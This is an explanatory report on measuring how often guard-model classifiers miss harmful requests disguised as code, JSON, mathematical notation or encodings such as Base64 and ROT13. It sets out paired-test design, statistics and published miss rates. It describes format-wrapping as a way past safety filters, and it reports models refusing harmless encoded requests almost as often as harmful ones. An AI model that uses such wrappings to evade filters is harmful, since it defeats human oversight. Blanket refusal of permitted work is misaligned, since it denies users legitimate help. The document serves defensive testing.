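# How often guard models miss harmful requests written as code, data formats, mathematical notation or ciphers

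## Guard models, miss rates and the formats they are tested on

A guard model is a classifier that labels text passing between a user and an AI system as harmful or harmless. It is separate from the model that writes the answer. Developers add guards because the answering model sometimes fails to refuse harmful requests, and because a product may need stricter or looser rules than the model's maker intended.

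Most requests reach a guard model as ordinary sentences, but users can also write them as Python functions, JSON records, problems in set notation or Base64 strings. Large language models can often read and answer requests in these formats. If the guard cannot read them, it lets through harmful requests that it would have stopped in plain English. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the guard lets through. To interpret a published miss rate, readers need to know the kind of guard, its setting and the kind of format tested.

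### Where a guard sits and what it returns

An input guard checks the prompt before the answering model receives it, and an output guard checks the answer, usually with the prompt as context. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI agents mostly supply it. Their model, which Meta released openly, does both tasks with only a change in the wording of its instructions.

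For encoded text, it matters a good deal whether a guard checks the input or the output. In *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that users of its Bedrock Guardrails filtering service let encoded input through and check the answer instead. AWS argues that decoding every possible scheme would take computing time and raise false alarms on product codes and technical documents. A second filter catches requests for answers in encoded form. In a system built this way, an input guard that misses a Base64 prompt is working as intended, and only testing the output can show whether the whole system failed.

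Guards also differ in what they return, which determines what a tester can measure. Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for classification. Its input contains a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, and the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a line of category codes after "unsafe". Because the verdict is the first token, a tester can use that token's probability as a score, but some software doesn't expose it. For example, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library runs the later Llama Guard 3 and returns the verdict and codes but no score, according to the library's page on *Llama Guard*.

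Google's ShieldGemma Team built the score in from the start. In *ShieldGemma* (2024) the guard answers Yes or No to the question whether a text violates one particular policy, such as the one on hate speech. At the settings the team used for its evaluation, the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability the model gives to each word as its first token. The guard repeats this for each policy, and the highest score becomes the overall one. The team's complaint about some earlier guards was that a bare yes or no leaves a developer no threshold to adjust.

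Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, to give three verdicts in one pass: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The training data mixed direct and adversarial requests. Mozilla.ai's page on WildGuard confirms that the verdicts are yes/no, without calibrated probabilities.

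Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team trained pairs of models on differently balanced data and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. Users choose between strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts them as safe. A recall figure for Qwen3Guard is therefore incomplete without the mode. The Qwen3Guard family also includes a version that classifies an answer token by token while another model is still generating it.

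The large cloud companies sell guards as services or give them away. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, with an overall flag plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. In its guide *Moderation*, OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that thresholds may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. A miss rate measured through the service can therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

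Microsoft grades content by severity (safe, low, medium or high) in four harm categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AWS grades it by confidence, from NONE to HIGH, as described in *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The two services' settings run in opposite directions, so it is easy to misconfigure a test. Microsoft's "Low" threshold catches the most because it flags anything of low severity or worse, whereas AWS says its filters catch more at higher strength settings.

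A general large language model can be used instead of a specialised guard if it is instructed to decide whether a prompt is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guards, gave every general model the same instruction and ran each specialised guard in its native format. A general model's output depends on that instruction, so any report of its miss rate should include the wording. Some general models can also provide a score. The ShieldGemma Team got one from GPT-4 by reading the log probability of its first token.

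### Harm classifiers and jailbreak detectors

All the guards above are mainly harm classifiers, which judge what a request is asking for. Jailbreak detectors judge whether the user is trying to manipulate the model into breaking its rules. Product lists and leaderboards often show the two kinds of tool side by side, but their miss rates are not comparable.

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* is a typical jailbreak detector. It covers four classes of attack by users: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns inside a single message, role-play, and encodings or ciphers used to get round the rules. A blunt harmful question in plain English fits none of these classes. It also doesn't fit Microsoft's description of a harmless prompt, which covers requests in line with the system's intended use. The documentation adds to the uncertainty with a scenario in which the tool blocks prompts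 that ask for hate speech. Anyone relying on such a tool should test how it handles bluntly harmful requests, and it is safer to assume that it may let them through.

The reverse case, a harmless request in an adversarial wrapper, matters more here. If someone asks for a bread recipe in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a harm classifier should pass the request. A jailbreak detector may flag it because of the cipher, which could count as a success by the detector's own definition. Waibl and colleagues label such requests harmless in their benchmark because their subject is harmful intent. They describe dedicated jailbreak detectors as responding more to adversarial form than to intent. A high detection rate on encoded harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence by itself that a tool detects harmful intent, since a tool that flagged every encoded string would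 also score 100%. Testing harmless prompts in the same encoding is the only way to tell whether a tool is responding to the harm or to the encoding.

Some products detect both harmful content and jailbreak attempts. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category, for input only, alongside its harm categories, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Prompt Attack next to Hate, Insults, Sexual, Violence and Misconduct. The category such a guard assigns is worth recording because it shows whether the content or the disguise triggered the flag.

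A guard can also detect an attack without blocking it. Microsoft's sample response for Prompt Shields has one field for whether the service detected a jailbreak and another for whether it filtered the prompt. In the sample, the first is true and the second is false, so a tester who counted only blocked prompts would record a miss even though the guard had detected the jailbreak.

### The measures

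Recall, which Waibl and colleagues call the detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags. If a guard has an adjustable threshold, its recall and false-positive rate depend on the setting. An operating point is one setting together with the two rates it produces. The recall drop is recall on plain prompts minus recall on the same prompts in wrapped form, in percentage points.

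In an invented example, a guard scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and flags everything at or above a threshold. A tester has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a wrapped version.

| Flagged, out of 100 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 90 | 96 |
| Harmful, wrapped | 60 | 75 |
| Harmless, plain | 4 | 11 |
| Harmless, wrapped | 8 | 25 |

At a threshold of 0.5, recall falls from 90% on plain prompts to 60% on wrapped ones, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. Both "recall fell by a third" and "the miss rate quadrupled" describe this change correctly, but the second sounds much worse, so a reader who sees only one should work out the other.

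Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cuts the recall drop to 21 points, but it also raises false alarms from 4% to 11% of plain harmless requests and from 8% to 25% of wrapped ones. A 25% false alarm rate could make this threshold unusable for a product whose users often paste code. The guard is the same in both columns, so two studies of the same model could report quite different recall drops just because they used different thresholds.

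Guard papers often report none of these numbers directly. The ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard papers all lead with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful). In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

On the plain prompts in the table, the guard misses 10 harmful prompts at one threshold and 4 at the other, but F1 is 0.93 at both. The miss rate therefore cannot be calculated from F1 alone, or from the area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI reports for its moderation model. That area averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones.

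### The format families

A wrapped prompt keeps the meaning of a request and changes its form. The plain request in this illustration is "How do I bake bread?" As programming code it might become an unfinished function:

```python
def bake_bread(flour_grams, water_grams):
    """Return the steps for baking a loaf."""
    # to be completed
```

In JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as pairs of names and values, it might read:

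```json
{"task": "instructions", "topic": "baking bread", "format": "numbered steps"}
```

In Base64, which rewrites any data using 64 common characters, it is:

```
SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=
```

Mathematical or logical notation is another family of formats. The bread question could become a problem with a set of ingredients and a set of operations, in which the solver must find the sequence of operations that produces a loaf.

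These families keep different amounts of the original wording. The words "baking" and "bread" survive in the JSON record. In the function, they survive partly as a name and partly as a line of English inside the code. A mathematical version may keep a few nouns or replace them all with symbols. The Base64 string has no readable words. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, also counts as an encoding, though most people can read it at a glance. Waibl and colleagues group it with Base64 and ROT13, and AWS adds hexadecimal and Morse code. An average over "encodings" can therefore mix nearly normal text with unreadable text.

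An encoding follows a fixed rule, so a short program can convert thousands of prompts and convert them back without loss. Putting a prompt into code or mathematical notation takes a template or a rewrite by a person or a language model, and a rewrite can change the meaning or make the request less harmful. This is a particular problem in paired tests, where the guard judges both the original and the converted request.

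A guard may not receive every field of structured data. OpenAI's moderation covers the arguments and outputs of tool calls when they appear in the conversation, but not tool names, tool descriptions or schemas. Testers therefore have to check that a guard receives the JSON they want to test it on.

### Code as wrapper and code as subject

A request can be about code, written as code, or both. "Write a Python script that scales a bread recipe to any number of loaves" is a plain English request about code, while the unfinished function above is a request about bread written as code. The same distinction applies to harmful requests. Somebody may ask for malware in an ordinary sentence, or may put a request that has nothing to do with programming into a function.

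Published descriptions of guards tend to group harmful content inside code elements (the wrapper problem) with attempts to inject malicious code (the subject problem). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) presented coverage of both as a single extension. AWS's *Code domain support* divides the filters' inputs into natural-language text about coding, pure code, and mixtures of the two. For harmful content, the filters examine comments, variable and function names, string literals, and program logic. Llama Guard 3's Code Interpreter Abuse category concerns the subject problem, so its existence is no evidence of how well the guard detects a violent request written as a Python function.

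When a guard model passes a plain English request for malware, it is probably because its policy doesn't cover the topic or its training data had too few examples. Microsoft's four harm categories, for instance, have no obvious place for such a request. When a guard flags a request in English but passes the same request written as a function, its policy covers the topic and the change of form caused the miss. Only this second kind of miss counts toward a drop in recall between English and another form, so a set of malicious coding requests in ordinary English can't measure that drop.

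Harmless prompts need the same care. Rao and colleagues give "How to kill a Python process?" as an example of a safe request with alarming words in it. The question is about stopping a program, so a guard for a coding assistant should pass it, even when a developer pastes in the script that has hung.

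## How to test a guard on plain and wrapped versions of the same request

A paired test gives the guard each request twice, once in plain English and once wrapped, and compares the two verdicts. If they differ, the guard may have reacted to the form, but the wrapping may also have changed the request's meaning, or the guard's verdicts may vary even when the input stays the same. Most of the work in a paired test is ruling out these other two explanations. A test that uses one set of requests in English and a different set in code can't rule them out, and the second set may also be harder.

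### Choosing the harmful requests

The harmful requests should fall under the guard's policy and be absent from its training data. Testers usually take them from public benchmarks such as HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, but guard developers also train on public data, so the overlap can be large. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited their own guard, a small model for Russian and English, and found that at least 27.1% of their Russian test set of prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions) overlapped with the training data. The guard caught all but 4 of the 4,417 attacks in that set, but this recall is hard to interpret because the guard may already have seen more than a quarter of the set.

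Their search compared texts within one language, so they warn that low overlap on the English version does not prove independence. A search for overlap with wrapped prompts has a similar limit, because a text search will not match a request to its Base64 version.

Training data can bias a paired test in either direction. If the guard was trained on the plain requests, its recall on them is too high, and the drop in recall from plain to wrapped versions looks larger than it should. If it was trained on the wrapper, the drop looks smaller than it would for an unfamiliar wrapper. Oblakov and colleagues trained on eight ways of disguising text and tested on eight, five of which were also used in training. This is a fair test of known disguises but provides less evidence about new ones.

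A guard that does much better on a public benchmark than on newly written requests of the same kind may be overfitted to the benchmark. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 requests before development began and tested the model on them only once, after it was final. An outside tester can get similar protection by writing new requests, although someone then has to label them.

### Wrapping the requests

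When a program has put a request into a code or JSON template, the tester can check the result by converting it back, as with an encoding. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, did this for guards that judge an AI agent's tool calls. They rewrote each call as Python or as a shell command, parsed it back, and accepted the rewritten version only if the tool name and arguments matched the original exactly. Of 7,182 calls, 6,764 were in a format they could convert, and all of these passed.

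Putting a request into mathematical notation usually requires rewriting it, and safety-trained language models often refuse to rewrite harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) lost 29 of 714 requests, most of them about biology, because the rewriting model refused them. A test set built this way can lose some of its most serious requests without anyone noticing, so testers should count the requests in each harm category before and after wrapping.

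Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided most of this problem by using translation software, which does not refuse. They also prepared every rewording in advance and sent the same text to every model they tested. If each model had done its own rewording, the results would have reflected its skill at rewording as well as its safety.

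### Checking that the meaning survived

A guard should pass a wrapped request that no longer asks for anything harmful. If the tester still labels that request harmful, the guard's correct verdict counts as a miss, and the measured drop in recall is too large.

In an August 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured how often rewording a harmful request damages its meaning. They reworded 370 requests in four ways each and had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each rewording with the original.

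| Rewording | Intent preserved |
|---|---|
| Mixed Chinese and English | 94.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 93.8% |
| Paraphrase by translating out of English and back | 91.9% |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | 82.4% |

The indirect questions did worst because some turned a request for help into an abstract question. None of these rewordings is code or mathematics, so the percentages don't apply directly to those formats. But writing a request as mathematics also means rebuilding it from scratch, so 82.4% is a more sensible warning than 94.1%. The paper describes the 82.4% as approximate. The same judge also scored the models' answers, and there is no standard benchmark for checking whether a harmful request has kept its intent.

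Karne used a stricter procedure, counting two versions as the same request only if an answer to either would satisfy the other, with the same targets, quantities and constraints. Two judge models had to agree that the versions matched, and 242 of the 647 requests in the final set needed more than one attempt. Two people then checked 100 of the requests, each in three wordings. One found the intent preserved in 97% of them and the other in 100%.

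Karne removed 67 requests, including 24 because two of their versions differed only in paraphrase. Wrapped versions can have the same fault. If a JSON record holds the entire English sentence in a single field, the guard is still reading that sentence, so a small drop in detection is weak evidence that it can handle structured data.

With encodings, the tester can decode the string and compare it with the original, but this does not show whether anyone can read the encoded version. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed two people 572 Chinese characters that had been split into parts or rebuilt from similar-looking symbols. The two correctly identified the original character 99.13% of the time. If neither people nor the answering model can read a request, the guard has still missed it, but the miss is less worrying.

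The check for faulty items should cover every item, and the checker should not know the guard's verdicts. Testers tend to look harder at surprising misses. If they inspect only the misses, they will remove faulty items that count against the guard and keep those that count in its favour.

### Wrapping harmless requests in the same way

A test needs harmless requests in the same encoding to show whether a guard is reacting to the harm or to the encoding. A study from September 2026 shows how much a test can miss without them.

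Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four answering models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and its 100 harmless requests on matching themes. Each model received every request in plain text and in an encoded version, which replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and came with a short introduction announcing the encoding. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

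| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On encoded harmful requests, the four models' refusal rates differ by only up to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated that four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points at this sample size, so the gap is probably real but too small to rank the models. On encoded harmless requests, the rates differ by up to 69 points. Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often once they were encoded, while Qwen could still tell them apart much of the time.

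These models were refusing requests rather than classifying them, but a guard test has the same blind spot if it uses only harmful prompts.

The introduction also affected refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested it in front of ordinary, unencoded text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83% with the introduction alone. Qwen's rose from 11% to 12%, and reached 33% only when the letters were changed too. If a wrapper comes with its own instructions, a guard test should therefore include a version with those instructions around the plain request. Otherwise the tester may attribute an effect of the introduction to the encoding.

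Testing harmless requests can also reveal improvement that testing only harmful ones would miss. Zhang and colleagues compared successive stages of Tülu 3's safety training. Refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance, while refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. A benchmark with only harmful requests would have shown no clear change, or even a slight decline.

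Few researchers have reported how often models wrongly treat harmless text as unsafe when it is transformed in the same way as the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues examined eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, plus two benchmarks of excessive refusal, and found only one paper that reported this for its own transformation.

A guard tested only on clean text can raise far more false alarms in use than the test suggests. Oblakov and colleagues' guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in clean Russian, but 26.2% when the text looked as if someone had typed it with the wrong keyboard layout.

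The harmless requests should match the harmful ones by topic. Oblakov and colleagues paired requests about drugs with requests about pharmacology, and requests about fascism with requests about its history. If the harmless set consists of recipes and travel questions, a guard can do well just by recognising topics. Differences in length can also reveal which requests are harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that their harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and their harmless ones 74. Ranking by length alone would place a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 65% of the time, and encoding preserves the difference in length. Correcting for length changed their results very little, but checking it takes almost no effort.

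### Fixing the threshold

If the guard produces a score, the tester should choose the threshold using harmless traffic before looking at any harmful results. The size of the drop depends on the threshold, as the invented example in the previous section showed, so a tester who has already seen the harmful results can choose a threshold that makes the drop look large or small, perhaps without meaning to.

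Testers should set a guard's threshold using traffic like the product's own. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats, but at the same thresholds the guards flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of chats from a second source. A report should say which traffic was used to set the threshold, because the 1% false-positive rate applies only to that traffic.

The tester should use the same threshold for plain and wrapped prompts. A separate threshold for encoded text makes sense only if the deployed product will detect encodings and apply that threshold. Ordinary chats contain few encoded requests, so a low false-positive rate on those chats is almost no evidence of how often the guard flags harmless wrapped prompts. The tester has to measure that rate separately at the chosen threshold.

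Some guards return only a verdict and have no threshold to set. For these, the tester should choose the mode in advance, such as Qwen3Guard's strict or loose mode, and report that mode's false-positive rate. It also helps to write down the other decisions beforehand. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed their protocol, test items and measures of background noise before running any guard on the rewritten tool calls.

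### Running both versions and a placebo

Both versions should go through the same software with the same settings, preferably in the same run. Oblakov and colleagues scored their guard on the same rows with two test programs. One counted 354 misses among 2,756 harmful requests and the other 339. False alarms among 3,599 harmless requests were 475 in one program and 500 in the other. These differences are small, but they would look like an effect of the wrapping if a tester ran the plain prompts in one program and the wrapped prompts in the other.

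Wrapped text can also cause technical failures. Base64 makes text about a third longer, so a system with a length limit may cut off the end of a request. A guard may return an empty or garbled answer instead of a verdict. It is better to report these cases separately and say what the product would do with such a request, because leaving them out may make the guard look better than it is, and counting them all as misses makes a software fault look like poor detection.

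Even if the test runs properly, some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the wrapping. Zhang and colleagues found that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed when they repeated a run, even with random sampling turned off. A placebo control measures this background level by making a change that should not affect the verdict.

As their main placebo, Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a trailing space to the tool call, which changed between 0% and 5.2% of verdicts, depending on the guard and the dataset. They then subtracted this percentage from the percentage of verdicts that changed for each rewritten form. Their Python and shell versions also required an extra tool description, so they ran a second placebo that added the description without changing the call. For Llama 4 Maverick, a general model used as a judge, 6.8% of verdicts changed in the Python version on one dataset, but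 only 2.6 points of that were above the placebo. Adding the unused description alone raised this model's recall by 3.7 points.

For a guard that reads users' prompts, the simplest placebo is an extra space or line break at the end. If the wrapper adds boilerplate, a second placebo can put that boilerplate around the plain request. If the guard's verdict often flips under the placebo, the tester should repeat each prompt several times before drawing conclusions from a small drop in the detection rate.

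### Counting the results

With two verdicts for each request, there are four possible outcomes. The following numbers are invented. A tester gives a guard 200 harmful requests in both forms and gets these results:

| | Caught when wrapped | Missed when wrapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caught when plain** | 116 | 64 | 180 |
| **Missed when plain** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

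Recall is 180/200, or 90%, on plain requests and 120/200, or 60%, on wrapped ones. The recall drop is 30 points. The 116 requests caught in both forms and the 16 missed in both cancel out, so the drop can also be calculated from the changed verdicts alone:

(64 − 4) / 200 = 0.30.

The uncertainty depends on the changed verdicts too. If b is the number caught only when plain, c the number caught only when wrapped, and n the number of pairs, the approximate 95% margin is

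1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(68 − 18) / 200, or about 7 points either way, so the drop is probably between 23 and 37 points. With 50 requests and the same proportions, the margin would be about 14 points. If the tester had saved only the two recall figures and treated them as separate groups, the margin for 200 requests would be 8 points. Zhang and colleagues had kept item-by-item verdicts only for the encoded prompts, so they had to report wider margins than necessary for some comparisons.

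McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, using only the 68 requests whose verdict changed. If the form made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 64 to 4 would be less than one in a trillion. The test can't detect much when few verdicts change. Even if five change and all go the same way, the p-value is 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. So a small test that finds no significant drop doesn't show that the guard is robust.

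Another useful figure is the share of requests caught in plain English that the guard misses when they are wrapped, which here is 64/180, or 36%. It is larger than the 30-point drop because it leaves out the 20 requests that the guard missed in plain English. Wang and colleagues used a similar measure when they tested 12 general models as moderators of Chinese text. After the characters changed, the models kept 75.7% of their originally correct decisions on harmful and harmless text combined. In the same tests, misses rose by only 6.1 points and false positives by 4.7.

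The 36% figure may overstate the effect of wrapping. It covers only requests that the guard caught in plain form, so random changes can only count as losses, and it leaves out the four requests caught only when wrapped. The placebo, which just adds a space, gives an estimate of this background loss. If the guard missed 4 of the same 180 requests after a space was added, the background loss would be about 2%, far below 36%.

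Harmless requests need the same four-way table, which gives the false-positive rate in each form.

Suppose the meaning check finds that 10 of the wrapped requests are no longer harmful. The tester should remove both versions of each, which leaves 190 pairs. The effect on the results depends on how the guard classified the removed pairs. Guards usually pass harmless requests, so the 10 are likely to be among the 64 caught only when plain. If all 10 were, plain recall would be 170/190, or 89%, and wrapped recall would be 120/190, or 63%. The drop would shrink from 30 points to 26, and the share of requests caught when plain but missed when wrapped would fall from 36% to 54/170, or 32%. If all 10 were instead among the 16 missed in both forms, the drop would grow to 32 points.

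Ten faulty items out of 200 is a 5% failure rate, lower than the rate for any of the four rewordings in Zhou and colleagues' study. At the 17.6% rate of their indirect questions, about 35 items would be faulty. If all of those were among the 64, the true drop would be only about 15 points, half the drop the tester first measured.

Testers who try several formats should also compare the results for each request across all of them. Zhou and colleagues compared five answering models on the original requests and four rewordings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only 6 of the 20 differences in unsafe answers were significant, and most of those were towards safer behaviour. But between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. When the researchers repeated the original wording five times on two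 of the models, none of the 370 requests changed in this way. The averages hid these failures because different requests failed in different wordings. A guard test with several formats should therefore report both the drop for each format and the share of requests missed in at least one of them.

### Why attack success is not a miss rate

Many papers on wrapped prompts report an attack success rate instead of a guard's miss rate. The term has several meanings:

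- the share of harmful prompts that a guard passes, which is the miss rate;
- the share that an answering model does not refuse, with no guard in place;
- the share that lead to an answer a judge considers harmful;
- the share that get past a guard and then produce a harmful answer.

A test may also allow several attempts per request. Karne, for example, counted a request as answered if at least one of eight responses complied. The resulting rate will usually be higher than one based on a single attempt, even for the same model and prompts.

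A test without a guard doesn't measure what a guard would catch. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success of 0% to 1.5% for Base64 and ROT13 on five answering models without the paper's own defence. The models may have recognised the requests and refused, or they may have been unable to read them, so these results don't show that the encodings are harmless or that guards catch them. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models, similar in size to most of these five, could decode Base64. A larger model behind a guard might read it easily.

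The judge adds another source of error. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge that marked 61% to 70% of responses to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks. It was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, so they decided not to report any attack success rates.

Even when a test includes a guard, the success rate of the whole system does not reveal the miss rate:

system attack success = miss rate × share of missed requests that get a harmful answer.

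In the invented example, the guard misses 80 of the 200 wrapped requests, a miss rate of 40%. With that same miss rate, attack success can range from 0%, if the answering model can't read the wrapper, to 40%, if it gives a harmful answer to every request the guard misses. So when each request gets one attempt, a published attack success rate of 10% shows only that the guard missed at least 10% of the requests.

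Dividing attack success by the rate at which the model answers harmful requests without a guard gives the guard's miss rate only if the guard is equally likely to miss the requests the model would answer and those it would refuse. In Karne's test with indirectly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that the answering model refused but only 4% of those it answered. Karne recorded the guard's verdict and the model's response separately for each request, which made it possible to calculate these two rates and count the requests that got past both the guard and the model.

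## How often guards miss the plain-text version

Published miss rates for plain English requests range from about 1% to 75%, and a single guard's results can differ by 60 percentage points. Most of that spread comes from differences between test sets. A plain-text miss rate is therefore useful as a baseline only if it is reported with the dataset and the false-positive rate.

### Open guards on six public datasets

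In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their new guard with existing ones on 6,956 prompts from six public datasets. Recall on harmful requests was 63.4% for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), 63.6% for Llama Guard 4 and 90.5% for WildGuard. The table gives these results as miss rates and adds both modes of Qwen3Guard.

| Guard | Harmful requests missed | F1 | Harmless requests flagged |
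|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 36.6% | 68.8 | about 6% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 36.4% | 65.5 | at most 17% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 9.5% | 77.8 | 11% to 17% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 22.0% | 83.7 | at most 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 5.2% | 76.5 | 16% to 20% |

The paper gives no false-positive rates, so the last column is calculated from its accuracy figures and the counts of harmful and harmless prompts in an older study of the same datasets by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For most guards, these numbers give only a range for the false-positive rate, but they show that WildGuard had both higher recall and more false positives than Llama Guard 3.

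In the two Qwen3Guard rows, loose mode misses four times as many harmful requests as strict mode. Its F1 is still higher because about two thirds of the prompts are harmless, and it raises far fewer false alarms on them.

F1 does reveal the miss rate when every prompt in a dataset is harmful. False alarms are then impossible, and

recall = F1 / (2 − F1).

One of these datasets, HarmBench, contains 239 harmful requests. The published F1 scores on HarmBench imply miss rates of 1% for WildGuard, 2% for Llama Guard 3 and 5% for Llama Guard 4. Roblox Guard 1.0 has a higher average F1 score than WildGuard across the six datasets (79.9 against 77.8), but it missed a third of the HarmBench requests.

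The measured miss rate also depends on how researchers combine datasets. ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, supplies 41% of the prompts in this comparison, but only 362 of its 2,853 messages are harmful. The recall figures appear to weight each dataset by its total size, including harmless prompts. Applying that weighting to the 2024 results for Llama Guard 3 gives a recall of 63.3%, almost exactly the newer figure. Pooling the 2,210 harmful prompts instead gives 70.0%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate on these datasets can therefore be calculated as either 37% or 30% from the same verdicts.

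Liu, Huang and colleagues published a table of miss rates on each dataset for the first three versions of Llama Guard. The table is now mostly of historical interest, but few newer papers give this much detail.

| Dataset | Missed by Llama Guard 1 | Missed by Llama Guard 2 | Missed by Llama Guard 3 | Harmless prompts flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 13.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% | none in set |
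| HarmBench | 49.8% | 11.3% | 2.1% | none in set |
| XSTest | 17.0% | 12.5% | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 28.9% | 27.4% | 21.5% | 9.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 60.9% | 43.6% | 34.9% | 4.4% |
| Aegis | 39.9% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 2.4% |
| ToxicChat | 53.0% | 62.7% | 50.0% | 5.0% |

Over three versions, misses on HarmBench fell from half to almost none, while misses on ToxicChat hardly changed. Researchers wrote the HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests requests to be clearly harmful, whereas the ToxicChat messages came from ordinary users. Policy changes may also explain some of the improvement on HarmBench, which includes requests for copyrighted text.

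Tests of wrapped prompts usually start from sets like HarmBench. Many guards catch close to 100% of those requests in plain text, so recall has plenty of room to fall when the requests are wrapped. But the requests are blunt, so this baseline may be far higher than the guards' recall on the harmful messages a product receives.

The same study found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. A small change in the threshold is therefore unlikely to catch many of the harmful requests they missed.

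Guards that check answers have lower baseline recall. In the REALGUARD comparison, recall on harmful responses was 53.6% for Llama Guard 3, 52.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 72.3% for WildGuard, though on a partly different group of datasets. These figures may overstate how well the guards judge answers, because an output guard can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that an early version of its own output guard did this. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, the guard classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A guard that relies on the prompt might do much worse if the prompt were in Base64, even if the answer were in plain English.

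### Fourteen guards on 79,331 texts

A much larger test produced much higher miss rates. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 43,393 texts labelled unsafe and 35,938 labelled safe. The false-positive rates below are calculated from these counts and the paper's reported recall and precision.

| Guard | Unsafe texts missed | Safe texts flagged |
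|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, controversial counted as unsafe | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, controversial counted as safe | 53% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 75% | 7% |

Llama Guard 4 missed 67% here and 36% in the REALGUARD comparison. The most likely reason for the difference is that about 85% of the texts here come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web, most of which don't ask an AI system for anything. An automatic tool, Perspective, had scored each fragment for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a fragment as unsafe if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5, so a fragment full of swearing counts as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones,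 probably because swearing alone doesn't break its policy.

The 0.5 cutoff also has a large effect. Qwen3Guard's miss rate is 29% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 8% with a cutoff of 0.7. The guard's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the definition of unsafe.

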